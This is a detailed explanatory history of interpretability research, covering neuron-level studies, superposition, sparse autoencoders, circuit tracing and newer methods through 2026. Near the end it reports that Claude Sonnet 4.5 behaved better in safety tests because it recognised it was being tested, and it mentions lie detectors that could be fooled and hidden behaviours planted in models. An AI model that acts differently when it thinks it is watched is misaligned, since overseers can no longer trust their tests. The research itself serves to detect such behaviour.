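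Unlike heat maps, the experiment had a clear measure of success, because a player's moves could be compared with AlphaZero's to see whether the player had found the right idea. But four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. The players' comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the moves, though it is hard to judge how fully.

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks other tools, perhaps also AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. According to an excerpt described by Newsroom America, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can win with an idea they cannot put into words, but a physicist would probably want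 a method they could explain to colleagues.

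## Reading networks one neuron at a time

Browne and Swift concluded that explaining an image network would require finding meaningful quantities in its hidden layers. Chris Olah had begun looking for such quantities at OpenAI in 2018 by studying single neurons and the weights that connect them. Researchers came to call this mechanistic interpretability, which means working out a trained network's computations from its neurons and weights. The work is much easier if individual neurons stand for things a person can name, and researchers have disagreed since 2020 about how often they do.

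### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, which had won the 2014 ImageNet contest under the name GoogLeNet. Zeiler and Fergus had already visualized what AlexNet's filters responded to. Olah's group also wanted to know how InceptionV1's weights produced its neurons' responses. After studying neurons for thousands of hours, they believed the typical neuron was understandable.

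Their most thorough example was a family of neurons in an early layer. Each responds to a curve at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle. The group had several kinds of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

- When a program adjusted an image to make one of the neurons respond as strongly as possible, the image filled with curves. According to *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, this happened even when the program had an incentive to produce different kinds of image.
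- The neurons responded to artificial drawings of curves at the right angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded and the next neuron in the family began to respond.
- Each neuron gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors. Its positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, and detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights.
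- The researchers wrote a new set of weights by hand from this description, and it behaved much like the original.

The last test is unusually strong because it showed that the description was accurate enough to rebuild the curve detectors, whereas nobody could rebuild part of a network from a heat map. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a curve detector might still respond, rarely or weakly, to something other than curves, and that they did not understand many of its smaller weights.

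They also traced a larger circuit (their term for a group of connected features) that recognises dogs' heads. Over several layers, one set of neurons detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each set suppresses the other. This suppression makes the circuit behave partly like the small network whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

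### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One neuron, numbered 4e:55, responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues decided that these had nothing in common, because the images they generated to activate the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They called such neurons polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons make the weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a reader cannot separate them.

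A circuit for cars suggested how such neurons might arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. It connects to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, and that layer seems to have no neuron just for cars. Since the network had already separated cars from other things, Olah and colleagues thought that mixing them again must be useful. They proposed that the network was saving neurons by letting concepts share them, and called this superposition.

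*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron seems to respond to several things, from superposition, which is one hypothesis about the cause. Polysemanticity could also arise without superposition. For example, a network could store two concepts in two neurons by making one neuron their sum and the other their difference. Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

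### How two units can hold five concepts

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company to which Olah had moved, showed that superposition could occur in a very small network. The network received a list of concept values *x*, squeezed it through a few hidden units, and tried to reproduce the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = max(0, *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is the table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of constants. Training reduced the squared differences between *x* and *x′*, counting errors more heavily for concepts the researchers had marked as important.

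With five concepts and two hidden units, one solution places the concepts at the corners of a regular pentagon. The table shows the value of each unit when one concept is present.

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Key | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To test for a concept, the network multiplies the current unit values by that concept's row, adds the results, subtracts 0.31, and sets any negative result to zero. When only the dog is present, the test for "dog" gives 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The tests for "apple" and "key" give 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two give negative numbers, which become zero. The network has recovered the right concept even though neither unit responds only to dogs. Unit 1 also responds to apples and keys, so someone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic.

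The method can fail when two concepts are present together. For a dog and a heart, the unit values add up to 0.19 and 0.59, in the direction of "apple". The tests for "dog" and "heart" both give zero, and only the test for "apple" gives a positive number. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, warns of this confusion with the same three words.

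Whether the saving is worth the errors therefore depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of the five is present independently in 1 per cent of cases, two or more are present in about 0.1 per cent. If each is present in half of cases, that figure rises to 81 per cent. Elhage and colleagues found that when concepts were common, the trained network used one unit for each of the two most important and ignored the rest. As concepts became rarer, it stored four and then all five.

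The experiment showed how superposition could work, but it used a network deliberately built with too few units, so it could not show that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 had the same cause.

### Predicting units in nine vision models

If a shortage of units caused the mixing, larger networks might have clearer neurons. In 2023 Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested whether people found the units of larger and newer vision models easier to understand. They collected more than 120,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, including GoogLeNet.

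Participants saw one set of images that activated a unit strongly and another that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They could do much better than the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not improve with a model's size or the number of images it was trained on. None of the newer models had units that were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's, and units in some of the latest models seemed harder to predict.

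Over nine years, the models had become far more accurate, but their units had not become easier to understand. This is evidence of a lag, but not that growth alone caused it, since size by itself made no clear difference. The test was also fairly lenient. It used images from the extremes of each unit's responses, and people did worse with less extreme ones. Participants could also pick the right image by resemblance without being able to name what the unit detected.

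### GPT-4's explanations of 307,200 neurons

People cannot inspect every neuron in a language model. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 of the kind researchers usually study. At one minute each, a person working 40 hours a week would need about two and a half years. Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI therefore had GPT-4, a much more capable model, explain them all in 2023. For each neuron, the procedure was as follows:

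1. GPT-4 received passages that activated the neuron strongly, along with the neuron's activation (its output) at each word or part of a word. It wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to.
2. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the explanation and some new passages, and predicted the activation at each word on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program calculated the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

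Suppose a neuron responds to the word "may" in any sense, and GPT-4 explains it as "names of months". In the sentence "She may leave in May", the real activations might be 0, 9, 0, 0 and 9, while GPT-4 would predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 from that explanation. The score would be 0.61. If the explanation were "the word *may*", GPT-4 would predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, and the score would be 1.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. By the project's most generous measure, which required a score above 0.7, the share was about 1.7 per cent. A correlation of 0.7 means the explanation accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

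A neuron could score low because it had no describable role, because GPT-4 missed that role, or because GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good explanation. Explanations written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing was not the only problem. But GPT-4 made the predictions for those explanations too, and poor predictions could have lowered their scores. The 1.7 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of what the method could explain in 2023 than of how many neurons had a clear role.

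At the time, many researchers thought results like this confirmed that neurons were the wrong thing to study. Some began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts the neurons seemed to mix.

### The cat-and-car neuron as a V-shape detector

Cammarata, who co-wrote both *Zoom In* and the GPT-4 study, later moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argued that the field had been mistaken. He claims that researchers can now understand most neurons, including those in models with trillions of parameters.

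Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. He noticed the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model. HeadTopics also reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

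This contradicts *Zoom In*, which considered and rejected a shared feature. The new reading accounts for more of the neuron's responses, and the inhibition by round shapes is hard to explain if the neuron is just a mixture of cats and cars. It is less clear how a V shape accounts for the cats' legs. Both readings began with a person looking at pictures and deciding what they had in common, so the V-shape reading needs tests like those Olah's group applied to curves, such as artificial drawings and hand-written weights.

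Cammarata also argues that the circuit that gave superposition its name is not evidence of it. If the network had stored its car feature in the dog neurons to save space, later neurons should recover it, but he found none that took that combination of neurons as input. The circuit was the only example he and Olah had published, and he knows of no others.

His retrained networks are stronger evidence. Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on faults in its architecture. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, though this was his own judgement. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts together. Instead, a small network had one neuron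 for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron adds responses related to its earlier ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

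Another of Cammarata's examples, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, is a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an enthusiastic essay about this work, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until somebody realises that they all come from Italy. But an ingenious person can find a link between the items on almost any list. To show that this neuron detects Italian products, a researcher would have to predict its response to new items, such as an Italian scooter and a German sports car.

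### Why 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent are not comparable

Cammarata tried to quantify his claim with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job and another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He also returned to GPT-2 XL.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
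|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | A short explanation must predict activations | One main meaning | One main job, often with small offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | Roughly 90% |

The two results for GPT-2 XL show that most of the difference comes from the method, since the share rose from 1.7 per cent in 2023 to about 70 per cent in 2026 for the same model. Chance in choosing the 500 neurons could account for only about four percentage points either way. Cammarata had better tools and AI assistants in 2026, but he was also asking an easier question. He judged whether a neuron had "one main meaning", whereas a good score in 2023 required an explanation precise enough to predict how strongly the neuron responded to each word. The invented "may" neuron, for example,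 has one clear meaning but would have failed the 2023 test if its explanation were slightly wrong.

The audit also changed what it counted for Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit treated each sign as a separate pole. A neuron that responded positively to tax law and negatively to football would count as two poles with one meaning each, though a person might reasonably say the neuron had two meanings.

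The result also depends on whether weak activations count. Cammarata's examples include a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting the weak responses gives the neuron more jobs, though related ones. He warns that the percentage changes with such choices and is only a rough guide. His tool also made mistakes, such as reporting unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron. It looked only at the preceding words, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is good work that some readers overhyped, also says that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison.

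### Objections from other researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires with a neuron for socks.

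This second objection would remain even if every neuron had a clear name. The small network from the beginning of this history has units that anyone can describe ("at least one" and "both"), but a reader still has to combine them to find out what the network does. Naming every neuron in a large model would still leave vastly more combinations to explain.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another Newsroom America summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can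 both be true, because knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing how a model produces its answers.

In 2024 Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps between the angles that the known neurons covered. These features were not apparent in any single neuron, so the network seems to represent them across several. She also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. These findings are a problem for the view that researchers can find everything important by looking at neurons one at a time. The problem would be more serious if later layers use the extra curve detectors, which is the test that Cammarata applied to the car circuit.

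Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits financially if people believe that models are readable. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The essay had not gone through peer review. Its conclusions may still be right, but the audits depend so heavily on judgement that people outside the company need to check them.

### The technical paper and the first outside tests

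The technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it did not directly check the audit of Qwen3-32B. All five authors, including Cammarata, are listed as affiliated with Goodfire.

The researchers first tested how much the weak activations matter. Like Kimi K3, the model uses only some of its parts, called experts, at a time. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those experts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that ignoring weak activations is reasonable when studying the model's average performance, though a weak activation could still matter in rare cases.

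They then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations by these patterns. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", a more cautious claim than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

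- A model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
- From the description, a model wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word-pieces.

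These tests address part of Potts's objection, because a description that was only a hunch would probably fail them. They are also better evidence than the audits, since they require predictions. But the first test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a particular neuron, and the second test covers only strong activations. None of the tests repeats the 2023 scoring.

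In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found further support by examining what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that single facts depend on many neurons, though usually ones with related meanings.

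In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried using neurons for practical safety work. They report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that others had modified.

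*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a little-noticed post on the forum LessWrong, tested the claim that few neurons matter at a time on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each word to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, still well above the 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues had kept in their model's experts. The number of neurons that had to be kept rose about twentyfold, while the number of parameters rose about a hundredfold, from 270 million to 27 billion. By this measure, a person would have more to read in a larger model, though the amount grows more slowly than the model does.

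## Mapping concepts and circuits in large language models

Cammarata defended the single neuron as a unit of analysis, but researchers at Anthropic later abandoned it. In a small language model, they found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these mixtures into individual concepts with sparse autoencoders. Researchers soon applied the method to some of the largest language models, and then tried to trace how the concepts combine to produce an answer.

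### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder receives the activity of one layer of the language model as a list of numbers *x* and tries to reproduce it. Its middle layer usually has many more units than the list has numbers. Researchers call these units features and hope that each will stand for one concept. Feature *i* has a strength *fᵢ* and a direction *dᵢ*, the pattern of activity that it adds to the reconstruction *x̂*:

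*fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* · *x* is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, and *bᵢ* and *c* are constants. If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average of

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, with a strength set by *λ*, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activity from only a few features at a time.

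Without the penalty on total strength, training would not favour one way of dividing up the activity over another. In the network that stored five concepts in two units, a dog sets the units to 1 and 0. An autoencoder could rebuild this exactly as "dog" at strength 1, or as "apple" and "key" at strength 1.62 each. The first has a total strength of 1 and the second 3.24, so the penalty favours the first.

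The penalty on total feature strength also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose it had one feature for each unit instead of one for each concept. An apple sets the units to 0.31 and 0.95, so reconstructing it would take a total strength of 1.26, whereas a single feature for apples would need a strength of only 1. As long as the concepts mostly occur one at a time, the penalty is lowest with one feature for each concept. But if dogs and hearts always appeared together, one feature for the pair would have a lower penalty than two, and training would not push the autoencoder to separate them.

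The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every feature. For a dog feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder reports 1 − *λ*/2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their version keeps a fixed number, *k*, of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

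### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues began with a very small transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. It had one layer of 512 neurons, and they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on it. In an autoencoder with 4,096 features, one feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) that activated the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, although the autoencoder had never received the model's predictions. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone studying only neurons would have missed the feature. The researchers chose this feature because it was easy to test, so it may not be typical.

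The next year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they set this feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

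The experiment shows that the feature affects the model's output, but not that "Golden Gate Bridge" fully describes the feature. It also activated more weakly for other bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

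OpenAI published its results for GPT-4 a few weeks later. The table compares the three projects.

| Model studied | Features | Share that never fired in a large sample | What the reconstruction preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 4,096 | – | About 79% of the benefit the model got from its neurons |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | At least 65% of the variation in activity |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | The performance of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation |

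The last column uses three different measures, and the results depend heavily on which one is used. Gao and colleagues also calculated a version of the first, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activity to zero. Their autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent, but they distrusted this figure because zeroing the activity they studied damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By their own measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted performed as well as a model given a tenth of GPT-4's training. They also admitted that many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

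### The cost of a complete map

Adding features reduces the error, but only slowly. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the share of the variation that an autoencoder misses, where *n* is the number of features and *k* the number active at a time:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

With 16 million features and 32 active at a time, the first part is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20. Halving the first part would take roughly 70 times as many features, or more than a billion. The second part does not depend on *n*, so adding features would not reduce it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activity may contain noise, or structure that such features can't represent. The formula is only a fit to the autoencoders they trained, and a different method might do better.

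Autoencoders with more features also need more training. The amount of text an autoencoder needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as *n*⁰·⁶⁵, where *n* is the number of features, and the computation per token grows in proportion to *n*. Ten times as many features therefore need about 4.5 times as much text and 45 times as much computation. When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results, it said that finding a full set of features with the same techniques would take far more computation than training the model had. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

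Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With *k* fixed, a larger model needed a larger autoencoder to reach the same accuracy, and adding features improved accuracy less. This directly supports the claim that models outgrew the methods for explaining them. The autoencoder worked on GPT-4, but it left more unexplained than a similar one would have in a smaller model.

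### Tracing the answer "Austin"

A list of active concepts does not show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing those steps in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses features that are mostly inactive to predict what the neurons in a layer and later ones will output, whereas a sparse autoencoder copies the layer's activity. The features can then stand in for the neurons, and a program can calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones.

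In tests on a smaller model, the best version of the substitute predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. To offset the substitute's errors, the researchers added a correction for each prompt that made the outputs match exactly. They also held fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". After the researchers had grouped similar features by hand, the main steps were as follows:

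1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that prepare the model to name a capital city.
3. Together, these activate features that make "Austin" more likely.
4. A weaker path runs straight from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it had identified the state as an intermediate step, even though the prompt never names it. Like cutting the tag out of the horse photographs, this tests an explanation by changing something and checking whether the result matches the prediction.

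The researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the diagrams left out much of the computation. They did not show why the model attended to particular words, and the corrections had no interpretation. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours, while a model may read and write many thousands of words in a single task.

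### Networks built with few connections

Another option was to build a network that was readable from the start. Bricken and colleagues had tried training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, and concluded that this approach could not work. They explained why with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time, and otherwise three words are equally likely. Its average error, by the usual measure for language models, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two concepts, two words are always equally likely, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

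OpenAI restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced nearly all of a small model's weights to zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the most extreme case. A neuron with only a few connections is much easier to follow, whatever it responds to, though this method does not remove the incentive Bricken and colleagues had identified.

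One circuit completes quoted text in Python code with a single or double quotation mark, matching the mark that opened it. Early in the model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another records whether they are single or double. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still did the task after the researchers deleted everything else in the model. On a set of similarly simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

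These sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they were far weaker than any commercial model. Rudin's argument that researchers should build readable models rather than explain opaque ones therefore has some support in language models, but only at a very small scale. The researchers also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one so that people could study the sparse one instead, but the results were preliminary.

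### Random networks that score as well as trained ones

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by its reconstruction error and by how well a language model can explain its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked these scores the way Adebayo and colleagues had checked heat maps. They trained autoencoders on open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

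For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features, then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature. At the largest model sizes, it was about as accurate on the random networks as on the trained ones. It did little better than chance on a control in which each word was represented by new random numbers every time it appeared.

An autoencoder can probably find features for individual words in a random network because the network treats the same word in the same way each time. These features are easy to explain ("the word *stop*"), but they show nothing about what a network learns in training. The features of the trained networks differed in one respect, which the usual scores do not measure. In later layers, they responded to a wider range of words, as features for more abstract concepts would, while those of the random networks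 did not.

Anthropic had made a similar comparison with its one-layer model in 2023, and the scores clearly separated the trained network from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The test therefore became less informative on larger models, where researchers needed it more. This result does not rule out meaningful features in large models. Changing the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude wrote, and researchers could see this effect without explanation scores.

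### DeepMind's move to practical goals

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, then tried them on practical tasks, including detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. The team expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of request because it would be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data. In results published in March 2025, such detectors did well on familiar kinds of request, but on new kinds they did worse than a simple weighted score of the raw activity, which was nearly perfect on both. The team decided to put much less work into autoencoders.

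On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team would try the simplest method first, even if it did not involve looking inside the model.

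The team had several reasons. It was disappointed by how little the more ambitious work, including its own, had achieved. Reconstruction error showed "no signs of going away", and the team thought it had learned little from the months it spent lowering it, because nobody knew how low the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment does not reveal what the first part did. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, which involved large models, long written reasoning and the use of outside tools.

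In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in its internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had obtained the direction by comparing the model's activity on just two prompts, and for this purpose it worked at least as well as anything they got from sparse autoencoders. The team corrected a misleading test while understanding very little of how the model worked.

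The change of strategy met several objections. One was that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score, and that the pragmatic approach does neither properly. Lindsey, whose work DeepMind praised, finds practical tasks useful for checking results but not for guiding research. His team's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model were made to think it was in real use.

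DeepMind conceded part of this. It did not claim that others should stop trying to reverse-engineer networks, and it still considered autoencoders good for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. It also warned that a lie detector could pass every test by recognising only open admissions such as "I should lie now". Proxy tasks let researchers compare methods of explanation by score, much as ImageNet did for image recognition, with the same risk that researchers will pursue the score and learn little else. But without such tasks, a team of specialists had worked for months unable to tell whether it was making progress.

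A lack of researchers was not the main problem by this time. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. He also reports that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it could put into words, and found that it also used this part for some of its reasoning. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is closely related to the gradients behind the simplest heat maps. For each layer, it calculates how a small change in the activity *h* would affect the activity in the final layer, now and at later words, and averages the result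 over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

The model's own table of weights, *W*, turns its final activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Norm" rescales the activity, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves the words that the activity tends to make the model produce. The output is a ranked list of words for each layer.

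In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

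Gurnee and colleagues then compared these directions with the rest of the model's internal pattern for a concept. They split the full pattern into the part that the lens could express using at most 16 words, and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variation. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. Part of this difference follows from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. More surprisingly, suppressing the first part left the model fluent but made it worse at complex reasoning.

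The researchers compare this to the global workspace theory of the brain, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once and the rest stays unconscious. They take no position on whether language models have experiences, and they list differences from the brain. For example, in the theory, signals circulate between brain regions, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers only once.

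The lens is easier to interpret than an autoencoder because it gives words from the model's vocabulary, so no person or second model has to guess what a feature means. It can also reveal things that the model does not write. During some safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

But the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly meaningless in about the first third of the layers. The part it can read never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activity, though a small signal can have large effects. Most of what the model computes is outside that part, including the processing that lets it parse a sentence or continue in the right tense without naming the structure or the tense.

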